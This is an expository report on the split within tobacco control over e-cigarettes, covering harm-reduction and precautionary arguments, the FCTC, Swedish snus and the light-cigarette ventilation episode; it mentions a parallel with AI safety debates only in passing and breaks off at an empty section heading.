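# The Dispute over E-Cigarettes in the Tobacco Control Movement, and Its Use as a Comparison for AI Safety

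## The tobacco control movement and the arrival of e-cigarettes

An e-cigarette, or vape, is a battery-powered device that heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into an aerosol that the user inhales, without burning anything. The Chinese pharmacist Hon Lik invented the modern version in the early 2000s, and from about 2010 it divided people who had spent decades fighting the tobacco industry together. Some wanted smokers to switch to e-cigarettes, since they thought them far less dangerous than cigarettes and knew how often smokers fail to quit by other means. They are known as the harm-reduction camp, after the public health term for lowering the damage a behaviour does without requiring people to stop it. The precautionary camp, whose position opponents call abstinence-only, wanted governments to restrict e-cigarettes tightly or ban them, because it saw them as a new route to nicotine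 addiction and a new business for tobacco companies.

PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a release from the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, put the number of tobacco users at 1.2 billion in 2024, down from 1.38 billion in 2000. It put the number of people who vape at more than 100 million, at least 15 million of them aged 13 to 15. The dispute over e-cigarettes can also be compared with a more recent one among people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence, who disagree over whether to halt development of the most capable systems or continue it with better safeguards.

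### A movement with one enemy

By 2010 "tobacco control" meant a loose alliance of medical bodies, charities, academics and officials of the World Health Organization (WHO). In Britain it included the Royal College of Physicians, the British Medical Association and the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH). The preamble to the movement's main treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), gives a fair list of the groups involved. It praises groups with no affiliation to the tobacco industry, including health professional bodies, academic institutions, and women's, youth, environmental and consumer groups (WHO 2003).

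These people had long agreed about what to do. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians published a report, *Smoking and Health*. According to the College's *The respiratory health of the nation*, it recommended more education about the hazards, tighter limits on sales to children, restrictions on advertising and on smoking in public places, higher taxes, disclosure of tar and nicotine content, and clinics to help people quit. The FCTC, written four decades later, has articles on nearly all of these and adds warnings on packs and action against smuggling. *Deaths from smoking*, a 2012 article in the *BMJ*, reports that speakers at a meeting to mark the 1962 report's fiftieth anniversary drew three lessons: no single measure was responsible for the progress, legislation had worked much better than persuasion, and tobacco companies had fought the controls throughout. Smoking still killed about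 100,000 people a year in the United Kingdom.

The companies' resistance did much to hold the alliance together. In 2001 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, unanimously affirmed that the industry had spent years deliberately trying to undermine the public health work of governments and WHO. The alliance probably also held because its members could support the same measures for different reasons. A doctor might have joined to prevent lung cancer, a youth worker to keep children from addiction, and a campaigner to beat companies that had lied, and all three could support a higher cigarette tax. As long as every proposed measure meant fewer cigarettes, fewer addicts and smaller profits, nobody had to say which of these mattered most.

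### The treaty

Governments adopted the FCTC in May 2003, and it came into force in February 2005. It had 183 member states, called Parties, as of 2023, according to *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* on TobaccoTactics, a website that a University of Bath research group runs to monitor the industry. The Parties adopt guidelines and decisions at a Conference of the Parties (COP).

Article 5.3 turned the movement's distrust into law by requiring Parties to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The COP later adopted guidelines that go further. Their first principle, as quoted in the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction* (2025), is that there is "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health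 policy. This was hard to dispute for cigarettes, but it is less obvious what it implies for a company that sells a product that might replace them.

The treaty's drafters did not have in mind companies that sell only batteries and nicotine liquid. The treaty defines the tobacco industry as the makers, wholesale distributors and importers of tobacco products, and tobacco products as those made wholly or partly of leaf tobacco. Such companies fit this definition awkwardly at best. The COP addressed the gap in separate decisions at its sixth and seventh sessions, inviting Parties to consider prohibiting or otherwise regulating e-cigarettes and to protect their policies from all commercial interests in these devices, including those not held by tobacco companies.

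The treaty's definition of tobacco control, in Article 1(d), includes "harm reduction strategies" alongside measures on supply and demand. The stated aim of all three is to improve a population's health by reducing or ending its tobacco use and reducing its exposure to tobacco smoke. The Global State of Tobacco Harm Reduction (GSTHR), a project run by harm-reduction campaigners, reads this definition as setting the scope of the whole convention. On that reading, a government that helps smokers switch to vaping is carrying out the treaty.

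The precautionary camp can cite Article 5.2(b), which requires Parties to adopt measures for preventing and reducing tobacco consumption, exposure to smoke and "nicotine addiction", since a smoker who switches to vaping stays addicted. In a 2025 document, the WHO FCTC Secretariat conceded that the COP had never specifically considered how to implement the part about addiction. The Secretariat also put "harm reduction" in quotation marks and described it as an unproven health claim that the industry and its allies use to market new products. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a campaign coalition, supported reaffirming both 5.2(b) and 5.3 in its brief for that year's COP, *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption, nicotine addiction* (2025).

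Article 1(d) is only a definition, and no later article requires anyone to practise harm reduction. Article 5.2(b) leaves open what a Party should do when a measure reduces tobacco consumption but prolongs nicotine addiction.

### Nicotine and tar

Cigarettes kill mainly because they burn tobacco. The smoke contains thousands of chemicals, many toxic and dozens carcinogenic. Its sticky particles are called tar. *Clinical study protocol on electronic cigarettes and nicotine pouches for smoking cessation* describes how tar paralyses and can eventually kill the cilia, the tiny hairs that sweep dirt out of the airways, so that toxins travel deeper into the lungs and from there into the blood. Carbon monoxide, a gas in the smoke, replaces oxygen in the blood and makes the heart work harder. Over decades, this damage leads to lung cancer, emphysema, bronchitis, heart disease and stroke.

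Smokers return to cigarettes because of nicotine. Inhaled smoke carries it to the brain within seconds, where it binds to receptors and triggers the release of dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and learning. The brain adapts to regular doses, so when the level falls the smoker becomes irritable and restless, and another cigarette relieves these feelings. A nicotine patch delivers the drug slowly through the skin, which is one reason few people become addicted to patches and many smokers find them a poor substitute for cigarettes.

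Michael Russell, a South African-born psychiatrist at the Maudsley hospital in London, did the most to separate these two facts. According to the obituary in *News analysis*, he concluded in a 1971 paper that nicotine drives smoking, and by 1974 he could measure precisely how much of it smokers took in. He found that they adjust their smoking to keep their nicotine level up. The problem with simply making cigarettes weaker is that smokers draw harder or smoke more of them to get the missing nicotine, and take in the tar with it.

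In the British cigarettes of the day, tar and nicotine yields were almost perfectly correlated (0.93), so smokers could not get less of one without getting less of the other. In *Low-tar medium-nicotine cigarettes*, Russell (1976) proposed cutting the average tar yield from 18 milligrams to around 6 while keeping nicotine at about 1.0 to 1.2 milligrams. *Why Don’t More Smokers Switch to Using E-Cigarettes* gives this wording for a remark from the same year that supporters of harm reduction have repeated ever since: "People smoke for nicotine but they die from the tar."

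If that is right, it is possible in principle to supply nicotine without the deaths caused by smoking. Russell persuaded a pharmaceutical company to produce the first nicotine chewing gum, an early form of nicotine replacement therapy, the licensed medicines that supply nicotine to people giving up smoking. Others wanted to go beyond short courses of medicine. *Tobacco harm reduction*, a 2006 paper, recommended smokeless tobacco to smokers who could not or would not quit, and criticized existing policy for leaving them to choose between quitting and dying. The argument is therefore older than the e-cigarette, though it was easier to ignore when the alternatives were gum and smokeless tobacco.

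Researchers still disagree about how harmful nicotine is, and Russell's remark does not imply that it is harmless. The Royal College of Physicians wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence of long-term physiological harm from nicotine when separated from the other constituents of smoke. Stanton Glantz, an American researcher in the precautionary camp, replied in *Why does the Royal College of Physicians report on ecigs* (2024) that the college had drawn on a small fraction of the relevant studies. In *The electronic cigarette* (2014), Schluger took an intermediate position, writing that nicotine is probably not a carcinogen in itself but affects many organs, and that long exposure damaged the airways of mice in ways whose relevance to humans was unclear.

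### The device

Most e-cigarettes have a battery that powers a small metal coil and a wick that draws liquid onto it. The coil switches on when a sensor detects the user inhaling or, on some models, when the user presses a button. It heats the liquid to between 100 and 250 °C, compared with up to 900 °C in the tip of a burning cigarette, and the vapour cools into a mist of fine droplets. The liquid is mostly propylene glycol or glycerin, with flavouring and usually nicotine. Because nothing burns, the mist contains no tar in Russell's sense and little or no carbon monoxide. The heat can still break down some ingredients into other chemicals, and the composition of the mist varies from brand to brand, so "the risk of vaping" is an average across quite different products.

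The earliest models looked like cigarettes and were nicknamed "cigalikes". *The scientific foundation for tobacco harm reduction, 2006-2011*, a review that argues for harm reduction, found limited trial evidence that they delivered only small doses of nicotine, though the familiar handling and puffing suppressed cravings to some degree. The larger devices that followed had refillable tanks and often adjustable power, and produced more mist per puff. Pod devices, which Pax Labs introduced in 2015, were small again. They use a cartridge that clicks into place, often filled with nicotine salts. These salts combine nicotine with an acid, which makes high concentrations less harsh on the throat. Disposable vapes came later and use much the same technology, but they are sold filled and charged, and users throw them away when empty.

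The improvement in nicotine delivery cuts both ways. A device that satisfies a twenty-a-day smoker is a better rival to the cigarette, and for the same reason it is more likely to addict a fifteen-year-old who has never smoked. (Heated tobacco products, which warm actual tobacco leaf, are a separate category, and the COP has ruled that they are tobacco products under the treaty.)

Schluger, a lung physician at Columbia University affiliated with the World Lung Foundation, a health charity, observed that e-cigarettes split the public health community almost as soon as it had reached a consensus on smoking. He noted with alarm that Reynolds, Lorillard, British American Tobacco and Altria had all bought into the e-cigarette business. The tobacco companies that the movement had fought were now selling the proposed remedy for smoking.

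The British movement appears to have been divided over whether to ban vaping in enclosed public places, while it agreed on several other rules. *Who thinks what about e‐cigarette regulation* (Patterson, Hilton and Weishaar, 2016) examined 104 British newspaper articles from 2013 and 2014 and counted who argued for and against which rules. There were 25 arguments for a minimum age of purchase and none against. Limits on marketing had 24 for and one against, from a smokers' rights group, and regulating e-cigarettes as medicines had 17 for and 2 against. The ban on vaping in enclosed public places had 17 for and 7 against, 4 of them from health charities. ASH saw no evidence of harm to bystanders, while the British Medical Association feared that smoking would come to look normal again. These counts come from newspapers, which may distort what people think.

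### The dispute as a sum

The formula below is this report's own illustration of the disagreement, and its numbers are invented. One unit is the harm that a lifetime of smoking does to one person.

- S is the number of smokers who switch to vaping because e-cigarettes exist, and who would otherwise have gone on smoking.
- r is the harm of vaping relative to smoking, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (just as bad).
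- D is the number of smokers who would have quit nicotine altogether but vape instead.
- N is the number of non-smokers who take up vaping.
- g is the share of N who go on to smoke because of it. The claim that this happens is the gateway hypothesis.

Net benefit = S(1 − r) − D·r − N[(1 − g)·r + g]

Each switcher's harm falls from 1 to r, a gain of 1 − r. Each person in D would have suffered no further harm and now suffers r. Most new vapers suffer r, but a share g of them end up smoking and suffer a harm of 1.

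| | Hopeful case | Gloomy case |
|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 30 |
| r | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| D | 50 | 50 |
| N | 200 | 200 |
| g | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Gain from switchers | 95 | 18 |
| Loss from those who would have quit | 2.5 | 20 |
| Loss from new vapers | 19.5 | 98 |
| **Net benefit** | **+73** | **−100** |

The same number of non-smokers start vaping in both cases, so nobody can tell which case is real from the number of teenage vapers alone. The result depends heavily on relative harm, r. In the hopeful case, raising r alone to 0.4 lowers the result from +73 to −46, and the break-even point is an r of about 0.26. But in the gloomy case, the result is still −12.5 when r is 0.05, the value implied by Public Health England's well-known estimate of "95% less harmful". It becomes positive only if more than about 43 smokers switch, rather than 30. Two people who agree on r can therefore still reach opposite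 conclusions if they disagree about how many smokers switch or how many young people go on to cigarettes.

The formula doesn't count any benefit or harm from dual use (smoking and vaping over the same period), or include young people who would have smoked but vape instead. It also combines gains for people who already smoke with losses for other people, many of them teenagers who never smoked. Someone who thinks exposing a child to a new addiction is worse than leaving an adult with an old one may refuse to add these gains and losses together.

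The calculation also counts only damage to health. Suppose addiction is bad in itself, as a loss of freedom, even if the nicotine never makes the user ill. Switchers were already addicted, so nothing changes for them, but addiction is now an added harm for each person in D and N. In the hopeful case there are 250 such people, and the net benefit disappears once each person's addiction counts as about 0.29 of the harm from a lifetime of smoking. Few people would put the figure that high, but a smaller one could still change the result in a closer case, and no trial can measure the right figure.

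## The case for harm reduction

Supporters of harm reduction start with people who already smoke. A product doesn't have to be safe to help these people. Etter (2015), in *E-cigarettes*, wrote that vaporizers need only be safer than cigarettes. Put together from its main statements, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Smoke does nearly all the killing, and nicotine does little of it.
2. More than a billion people still use tobacco, and most attempts to quit fail.
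3. A much less harmful product that smokers enjoy will reach many whom medicines do not.
4. Poorer people and people with mental illness smoke most, so they lose most from delay.
5. Strict rules on the substitute protect the cigarette.
6. Governments should therefore encourage smokers to switch, and regulate each product in proportion to its harm.

The Royal College of Physicians has defended versions of this argument since 2007, when e-cigarettes were just reaching Europe. *Harm reduction in nicotine addiction* (2007) concluded that alternative nicotine products could help people stop smoking and called for formal regulation of them. *Nicotine without smoke* (2016) judged e-cigarettes an effective aid to quitting and recommended promoting them, with regular checks for unintended consequences. *E-cigarettes and harm reduction* (2024) judged the evidence on quitting to be much stronger, but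 also called for prompt action against youth vaping.

*Balancing Consideration of the Risks and Benefits of E-Cigarettes* (Balfour, Benowitz and colleagues, 2021) is probably the most authoritative American statement of the case for harm reduction. All fifteen authors are past presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco, the field's main research society. They argued that American health organizations, journalists and politicians had concentrated on the risks to young people and neglected the adult smokers whom vaping might save.

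### Smokers whom medicines do not reach

The first premise is Michael Russell's, and the College quantified it in 2016, when it judged vaping unlikely to cause more than 5% of the harm of smoking. Critics dispute that figure, but for an individual smoker the argument would hold even if the figure were higher, because a product with a fifth of the harm would still spare a lifelong smoker most of the damage.

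Franck, Filion and colleagues (2016), in *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction*, put the success rate of existing treatments for quitting smoking at just over 15% after twelve months, among smokers who wanted to quit and had help. Franck and colleagues think the medicines fail partly because they supply nicotine and little else. A cigarette also gives the smoker something to do with the hands, a visible puff of smoke and a reason to stand outside with other people.

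*Harm Minimization and Tobacco Control* (Abrams, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) offers a more general explanation by placing nicotine products on three scales, which are how harmful they are, how much they appeal to users, and how much dependence they create. Cigarettes are at the top of all three, and patches and gum are near the bottom. The "sweet spot" is a product with low harm, high appeal and enough dependence to keep the user from going back to cigarettes. Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking organization, supported all the paper's authors.

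E-cigarettes work as a substitute for smoking partly because they are addictive, which most doctors would count as a defect. Abrams and colleagues accept this, writing that society may have to tolerate some dependence on a much less harmful product to be rid of smoking sooner.

There is some evidence for the sweet spot. Abrams and colleagues report that more smokers in the United States and Britain try to quit with e-cigarettes than with nicotine replacement therapy, and trials suggest that e-cigarettes work at least as well. The Royal College of Physicians noted that the success rate of attempts to quit in England rose along with vaping. If vaping caused the rise, it has produced some 30,000 to 50,000 extra quitters a year since 2013. That is less than 1% of England's adult smokers each year, but it adds up over a decade. The College put the cost at £65 for each year of healthy life gained,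 counted over a lifetime, while the health service routinely pays for treatments that cost £20,000 per healthy year.

### Who still smokes

*Different Smokes for Different Folks* (Giovenco, 2019) compares smoking rates across groups in the United States, where about 14% of adults smoked at the time. The rate was 23.1% among people who had not finished high school, 21.4% among people with household incomes below $35,000, and 24.5% among people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

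Kenneth Warner, one of the fifteen past presidents, thinks these figures help explain why policy has neglected smokers. In *Current focus on preventing youth vaping could hinder adults' efforts to stop* (Baeza Bickel, 2021), an interview published by his own university, he said that educated, well-off Americans rarely see anyone smoke and may believe the problem is nearly solved. He feared that many non-smokers ignore smokers because they "may not care that much about them". He called this a matter of social justice, since smoking accounts for a good part of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor.

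The case is more pressing for smokers with mental illness. The Royal College of Physicians found signs that e-cigarettes help them quit or cut down, including those who had failed before and those who did not want to stop. It also found e-cigarettes acceptable and effective in prisons and among homeless people. Clinics have had little success with many of these smokers, so their realistic alternative to vaping is often decades more smoking.

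On this view, delay leads to more deaths, even when regulators are only waiting for better evidence. Warner told Baeza Bickel that smoking kills 480,000 Americans a year, a disaster on the scale of COVID-19's first year, repeated every year. Abrams has cited an estimate of up to 6.6 million fewer premature deaths if most American smokers switched to vaping over ten years, according to the NYU College of Global Public Health, where he works. Because the estimate assumes that most smokers would switch, it shows how many lives are at stake but doesn't predict what any policy would achieve.

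The premise about inequality has a weakness, because vaping could improve everyone's health and still widen the gap between rich and poor if better-off smokers switch first. Boston University's *White and higher income smokers more likely to switch to vaping* reports this pattern, and a researcher quoted there suggests that attitudes, the type of device and financial barriers might all contribute. Franck and colleagues had expected little effect on the gap, because vapes cost about as much as the cigarettes smokers already buy. The College proposes aiming campaigns at people with mental disorders and people in social housing, and it reports good results from free starter kits. That seems right, but it supports a public programme, and leaving vapes to the market might do much less for the people Warner has in mind.

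### Rules that protect the cigarette

Vapes and cigarettes compete for many of the same customers. A rule that makes vapes more expensive, less pleasant or harder to find may therefore protect cigarette sales, even if nobody intends it to. The Royal College of Physicians points out that the countries that have banned vapes still allow the general sale of cigarettes, which are far more harmful. Warner objected to American states that raised e-cigarette taxes to "equalize" them with cigarette taxes while leaving cigarette taxes unchanged. He also opposed flavour bans, because adults tend to like the same flavours as children.

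Abrams and colleagues define the precautionary principle as resisting a new product whose effects are poorly known. Unlike the principle's usual defenders, they argue that withholding a less harmful product from people who already use a deadly one violates it, because the known danger continues in the meantime.

These writers all want the market regulated. Abrams and colleagues would tax products according to their harm, lower the nicotine in cigarettes while keeping it at satisfying levels in vapes, and ban menthol and other flavours in all smoked products. Warner and his co-authors would restrict e-cigarette sales to adults-only premises such as vape shops, which would keep flavours available but make them harder for children to buy. They would also raise cigarette taxes sharply and put a modest tax on vapes, because young people are the most sensitive to price. The College wants plain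 packaging, limits on shop displays and a minimum price.

Supporters of harm reduction disagree about flavours. *New Paper Calls for “Middle-Ground” Approach to Vaping Regulation*, an article in the magazine *Filter*, describes a paper in which Warner and three colleagues proposed banning a range of flavoured vaping products as well as flavoured tobacco. *Filter* favours harm reduction, and its publisher has taken grants from tobacco and vaping companies. The article predicted that the plan would annoy both supporters and opponents of harm reduction.

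How strongly these rules protect cigarettes from competition depends on how many smokers respond to more expensive or less appealing vapes by smoking more, and how many just vape less. The College concedes that nobody has measured the response to prices well in Britain. A rule also cannot always deter teenagers without deterring smokers. The College thinks that disposables and pod devices may suit smokers with mental illness best because they are easy to use, but disposables are also the type that young people use most. It nevertheless asked the government to consider banning disposables, partly because of the waste they create.

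### Needle exchange and the right to know

The moral case for e-cigarettes draws on programmes for people who inject drugs. Shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C, so needle exchanges hand out sterile ones. Clinics also prescribe methadone, a longer-acting opioid, to people addicted to heroin. Neither service requires its users to give up drugs first. Franck and colleagues cite strong evidence that harm reduction has lowered rates of both infections. According to a 2025 NPR story on GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, Derek Yach sees e-cigarettes as harm reduction too. Yach played a leading role in drafting the FCTC and later ran a foundation that the tobacco industry funded.

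Franck and colleagues add an argument from autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own life. People can't exercise it without accurate information, so a health authority wrongs smokers if it lets them believe vaping is as bad as smoking, even to protect children. Franck and colleagues answer the objection that addicts don't choose freely by arguing that addiction interferes less with a choice between two sources of nicotine than with a choice between nicotine and nothing. They admit that the argument is weaker if many of the people choosing are young or have never smoked.

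Many Americans are misinformed about how the harms of e-cigarettes compare with those of cigarettes. Abrams and colleagues cite a survey in which only 5.3% believed e-cigarettes to be much less harmful, while 37% thought them as harmful or worse. But correcting the error carries a risk, because people who think vaping is less harmful are more likely to take it up, whether or not they smoke. The College suggests printing the comparison on cigarette packs, where smokers will see it and most other people won't.

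The obvious objection to comparing vapes with needle exchange is that companies advertise vapes, lobby for them and profit from every new customer, including those who have never smoked. Health services and charities run needle exchanges and have no interest in recruiting new injectors. Franck and colleagues acknowledge this difference and reply only that it doesn't rule out a benefit. A better reply is that commercial sale helps vapes reach smokers who never go to a clinic. Condoms, which Abrams and colleagues list beside needle exchange as a success for harm reduction, are also sold commercially.

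Unlike condom makers, the large tobacco companies sell both the harmful product, cigarettes, and the safer alternative, vapes. The Royal College of Physicians found that they tell investors the new products add to cigarette revenue. It concluded that true harm reduction, which moves smokers to safer products without recruiting new users, is not a sustainable business model. This is a large concession from a leading supporter of vaping. Needle exchange is a good precedent for giving smokers vapes and telling them the truth about the risks, but it does little to justify how companies sell vapes.

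Franck and colleagues acknowledge that safer products attract new users, but they think this matters less than it seems, and they use a formula called the risk/use equilibrium to show why. If a product is X per cent less dangerous than the one it replaces, the number of users must grow by a factor of 100/(100 − X) before total harm returns to its old level. If X is 95, the factor is 20, so there would have to be 19 new users for every smoker who switched.

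But the formula assumes that no newcomer goes on to smoke. If 5% of them started smoking because they had vaped, about 10 newcomers for each switcher would cancel the benefit.

### Swedish snus

Before e-cigarettes existed, supporters of harm reduction could already point to Sweden, where many men use snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. Franck and colleagues cite evidence that smoking and tobacco-related disease declined among Swedish men as more of them took up snus. Swedish men have long had some of the lowest lung cancer rates in Europe, as one would expect if snus had replaced cigarettes, since snus users inhale no smoke.

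Snus also provides decades of experience with nicotine without smoke, which vaping is too new to offer. Abrams and colleagues report that nicotine does not appear to cause cancer even in former smokers who have used Swedish snus for decades. If so, the long-term risks of vaping would come mainly from other substances in the aerosol.

Critics made much the same objections to snus as they now make to e-cigarettes: that it prolongs addiction, that its long-term effects are uncertain, that it may lead to smoking, and that promoting it means dealing with tobacco companies. They can also question what the Swedish record proves. Smoking has declined in many countries without snus, so some of Sweden's decline probably had other causes. Swedish snus is also low in nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens found in tobacco, while some other smokeless tobaccos contain far more.

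Snus stays in the mouth, so studies of it can't show what decades of inhaling heated propylene glycol and flavourings will do to the lungs. This is the largest gap in the comparison with e-cigarettes. On the other hand, Franck and colleagues expect vapes to appeal to more smokers than snus does, because vaping is much more like smoking a cigarette.

It is also unclear how far success in a rich country with effective regulators would carry over to poorer ones. The Royal College of Physicians thinks e-cigarettes may be an opportunity only where institutions are strong. About 80% of the world's tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries.

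## The case for precaution, and the light cigarettes behind it

On 29 May 2014, 53 scientists, doctors and advocates wrote to Margaret Chan, then head of WHO, to argue that e-cigarettes could save many millions of lives. Three weeks later, 129 others, mostly public health specialists, paediatricians and cardiologists, wrote to urge caution. In *Electronic cigarettes* (McKee, 2014), Martin McKee, a professor at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine who sided with the second group, asked how informed people could reach such different conclusions. He thought the difference came from who had signed each letter. Many in the first group had worked on addiction and were thinking of the individual smoker, and a few had links to the tobacco industry. The second group was worried about the whole population, most of whom do not smoke.

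McKee's position was milder than the label "abstinence-only" implies. If e-cigarettes turned out to help smokers quit, he wanted governments to regulate them like any other system for delivering a potentially toxic substance, keep marketing away from children and non-smokers, and ban vaping in enclosed public places. He objected to promoting them before they were tested, which he compared to rolling out a new drug before its trials.

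WHO took a harder line in *WHO position on Tobacco Control and Harm Reduction*, a position paper it issued in November 2025, shortly before that year's COP. It wants countries that have banned vapes to enforce the ban rigorously against companies, though it did not ask every country to ban them. Where sale is legal, it wants governments to apply the FCTC's measures, including taxes, health warnings and a complete ban on advertising, to every nicotine product. It also wants a ban on flavourings, a limit on nicotine concentration and an end to online sales. It advises smokers to quit with licensed medicines and telephone quitlines, rather than with "consumer products that are designed to sustain addiction". WHO did not say whether vaping is less harmful than smoking, arguing that products and the ways people use them vary too much to generalize.

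### Unknown harms and new addicts

Smoking takes decades to cause most of its deaths, and nobody has yet vaped for forty years. McKee listed some early reasons for worry. Studies had found ultrafine particles in the aerosol at levels similar to those in smoke, and toxic metals from the heating element at typically higher levels. In other studies, nicotine promoted the growth and spread of tumours. None of this shows that vaping is as bad as smoking. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an American group that receives money from Bloomberg Philanthropies and wants all flavoured vapes off the market, accepts that levels of toxic compounds are generally much lower in the aerosol than in cigarette smoke. But the argument from ignorance requires only that the long-term risk could be large, and that many millions of people may be addicted before anyone finds out.

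In a blog post about WHO's paper, with the same title, Stanton Glantz (2025) made the stronger claim that e-cigarettes "as actually used" increase harm even for adult smokers. He gave no figures there, but the words "as actually used" matter because a smoker who vapes in the office and smokes at home may have gained very little, however clean the vape is.

For young people, the precautionary camp counts addiction itself as a harm, whatever the evidence on lungs shows. A fourteen-year-old is worse off as soon as she becomes addicted to nicotine, because a drug she did not previously need now takes up her money and attention, and she was too young to make the choice properly. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, more than 1.6 million American children vaped in 2024, and nearly 30% of the high school students among them did so every day. The Campaign also cites the US Surgeon General's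 conclusion that nicotine can harm the parts of the adolescent brain responsible for attention, memory and learning. WHO estimates that children aged 13 to 15 are on average nine times more likely to vape than adults.

In *National Survey Shows Long-Term Drop in Youth Tobacco Use* (2026), the Campaign welcomed significant declines in both vaping and smoking among young Americans between 2022 and 2025. These declines make the problem smaller, but the moral objection still applies to each child who becomes addicted.

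Flavours are the main target because they attract the young. In 2019 the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, joined the Campaign and six other organizations to urge the government to take all flavoured e-cigarettes off the market, including mint and menthol. One of the six was Truth Initiative, which had supported the "sweet spot" paper's authors a year earlier. People who accept harm reduction for adults may therefore still want strict rules to protect children.

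McKee also feared that vaping would make smoking look normal, or even glamorous, again. He noted that e-cigarette advertisements used almost the same imagery as cigarette advertisements of the 1950s and 1960s, with more modern clothes. The fall in smoking among young Americans counts against the simplest version of this fear. McKee's answer was that smoking was already in decline and that hard times also reduce it. In Cuba, smoking fell during the economic crisis of the 1990s and rose again with the recovery. This is a good reason not to credit vapes with every decline, but it would also make the fear that vaping normalizes smoking hard to refute.

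### The same sellers, and the unfinished programme

Gan Quan is a senior vice-president of Vital Strategies, a health organization that Bloomberg Philanthropies also funds. He calls harm reduction a legitimate goal for adult smokers, but thinks the industry has co-opted the term to sell nicotine for recreation. E-cigarette companies in the United States spent $859 million on promotion in 2021, two-thirds of it on price discounts, wholesale allowances and shop displays. Gan reports in *Nicotine's new frontier* that Philip Morris International earned 42% of its revenue from smoke-free products in the first quarter of 2025, so most still came from cigarettes. McKee proposed judging tobacco companies' sincerity about reducing harm by whether they stop making cigarettes.

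That test is probably too strict. A company that stopped making cigarettes would lose its customers to competitors, and few smokers would quit as a result. Still, McKee was right that the companies have an interest in being treated as partners. On the day the 53 signatories wrote to Chan, British American Tobacco made many of the same arguments in a press release and asked to be recognized as part of the solution.

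The precautionary camp also offers an alternative. Taxes, plain packs and marketing restrictions reduce smoking without creating new nicotine users, and most governments have not finished introducing them. According to the *WHO report on the global tobacco epidemic* (2025), only four countries have adopted WHO's full package of measures to reduce demand. McKee thought that supporters of harm reduction credited new products with declines in smoking that had other causes. He cited Swedish researchers who found that smoking had declined about as much among Swedish women as among men, although very few women use snus.

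But a government can raise cigarette taxes and encourage smokers to vape at the same time. The alternative is a reason to reject vaping only if vaping hinders it, for instance by taking up ministers' limited attention or giving tobacco companies a voice in policy. The count of four countries can also support the other side, since smokers elsewhere may wait a long time for the full package.

Much of the force of these arguments comes from the movement's memory of earlier "safer" products. Tim McAfee, a former head of the smoking office at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told NPR in the story on GBH that the promotion of vapes reminded him of filters in the 1950s and low-tar cigarettes in the 1960s and 1970s. He said every such product had turned out to be "an unutterable scam".

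### Filters and the smoking machine

The fullest account of that episode is the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), usually called Monograph 13. It begins in the early 1950s, when researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that tobacco tar painted on mice caused tumours. Many smokers quit, but most could not or did not want to. Cigarette companies added filters and advertised them by talking of scientific discoveries and hinting at medical approval. They had no tests showing that smokers took in less tar.

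The companies soon found that smokers abandoned a brand when its design actually reduced the nicotine they received. Their solution was a cigarette that gave little tar and nicotine when puffed gently and much more when puffed hard, a property the Institute calls elasticity of delivery.

In the official test, a machine took gentle puffs of 35 millilitres over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette had burned down to a fixed length. Industry researchers had chosen these values arbitrarily in the 1930s, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices US advertising, later adopted them. Measured by this test, the average tar in an American cigarette fell from 21.6 milligrams in 1968 to 12.0 in 1997. Brands with about 6 to 15 milligrams were called "light", and those with less were called "ultra-light".

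Companies could lower the score by making the paper burn faster, so that the machine took fewer puffs, or by lengthening the wrapping around the filter, so that the machine stopped sooner. Their most important method was to put tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. Philip Morris executives read in a 1956 memo that ventilation could serve as a "counter-attack" against health claims about smoking.

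Smokers compensated for the lost nicotine, as Russell had found, by drawing harder or smoking more. They also covered the holes with their lips or fingers, which the machine never did, and most did not know the holes were there. David Burns, the monograph's senior scientific editor, told CancerNetwork that this was "the perfect cigarette" from the industry's perspective, since a company could advertise less tar and still deliver a satisfying dose of nicotine.

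### A worked example

Take a cigarette on which air from the holes makes up 40% of the machine's puff. Of the 35 millilitres drawn, 21 are smoke and 14 are air. A smoker who is used to 35 millilitres of undiluted smoke needs a puff of 35 ÷ 0.6, or about 58 millilitres, to get it. In general, if air makes up a fraction d of the puff, the puff has to grow by d/(1 − d). The National Cancer Institute applied this formula to real brands:

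| Brand | Air in each puff | Puff needed for 35 ml of smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Light | 23% | 45 ml |
| Virginia Slims Light 100 | 40% | 58 ml |
| Carlton 100 | 83% | 206 ml |

Smokers also puff more often than the machine. Across 32 studies, they averaged 43 millilitres a puff and waited 34 seconds between puffs, while the machine waited 58 seconds. If each puff lasts two seconds, smokers draw about 72 millilitres a minute, roughly twice the machine's 35. On the cigarette with 40% air, an average smoker would therefore draw about 43 millilitres of smoke a minute, compared with the machine's 21, even without covering any holes.

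Few people can take a 206 millilitre puff, so on the lightest brands covering the holes matters more. Researchers taped over the holes of a cigarette with a machine-measured yield of 4.4 milligrams of tar. The yield rose to 7.0 milligrams with half the holes covered and 12.6 with all of them covered. Nicotine rose proportionally less, from 0.45 to 0.98 milligrams, so a smoker who covered the holes to get more nicotine also got more tar per milligram of nicotine. On the Cambridge brand, taping the holes and taking bigger, more frequent puffs raised the tar from 0.8 to 11.7 milligrams. The same puffing raised the tar from an unventilated cigarette by only 46%.

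Smokers did not always need to cover the ventilation holes to make up for the diluted smoke. When experimenters kept the puffing constant, covering the holes on Marlboro Lights, the best-selling brand, made no difference to how much carbon monoxide smokers took in. Such a lightly ventilated cigarette requires only a slightly larger puff, so the average smoker of light cigarettes probably made up for the dilution mostly by taking bigger puffs.

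### How health authorities were misled

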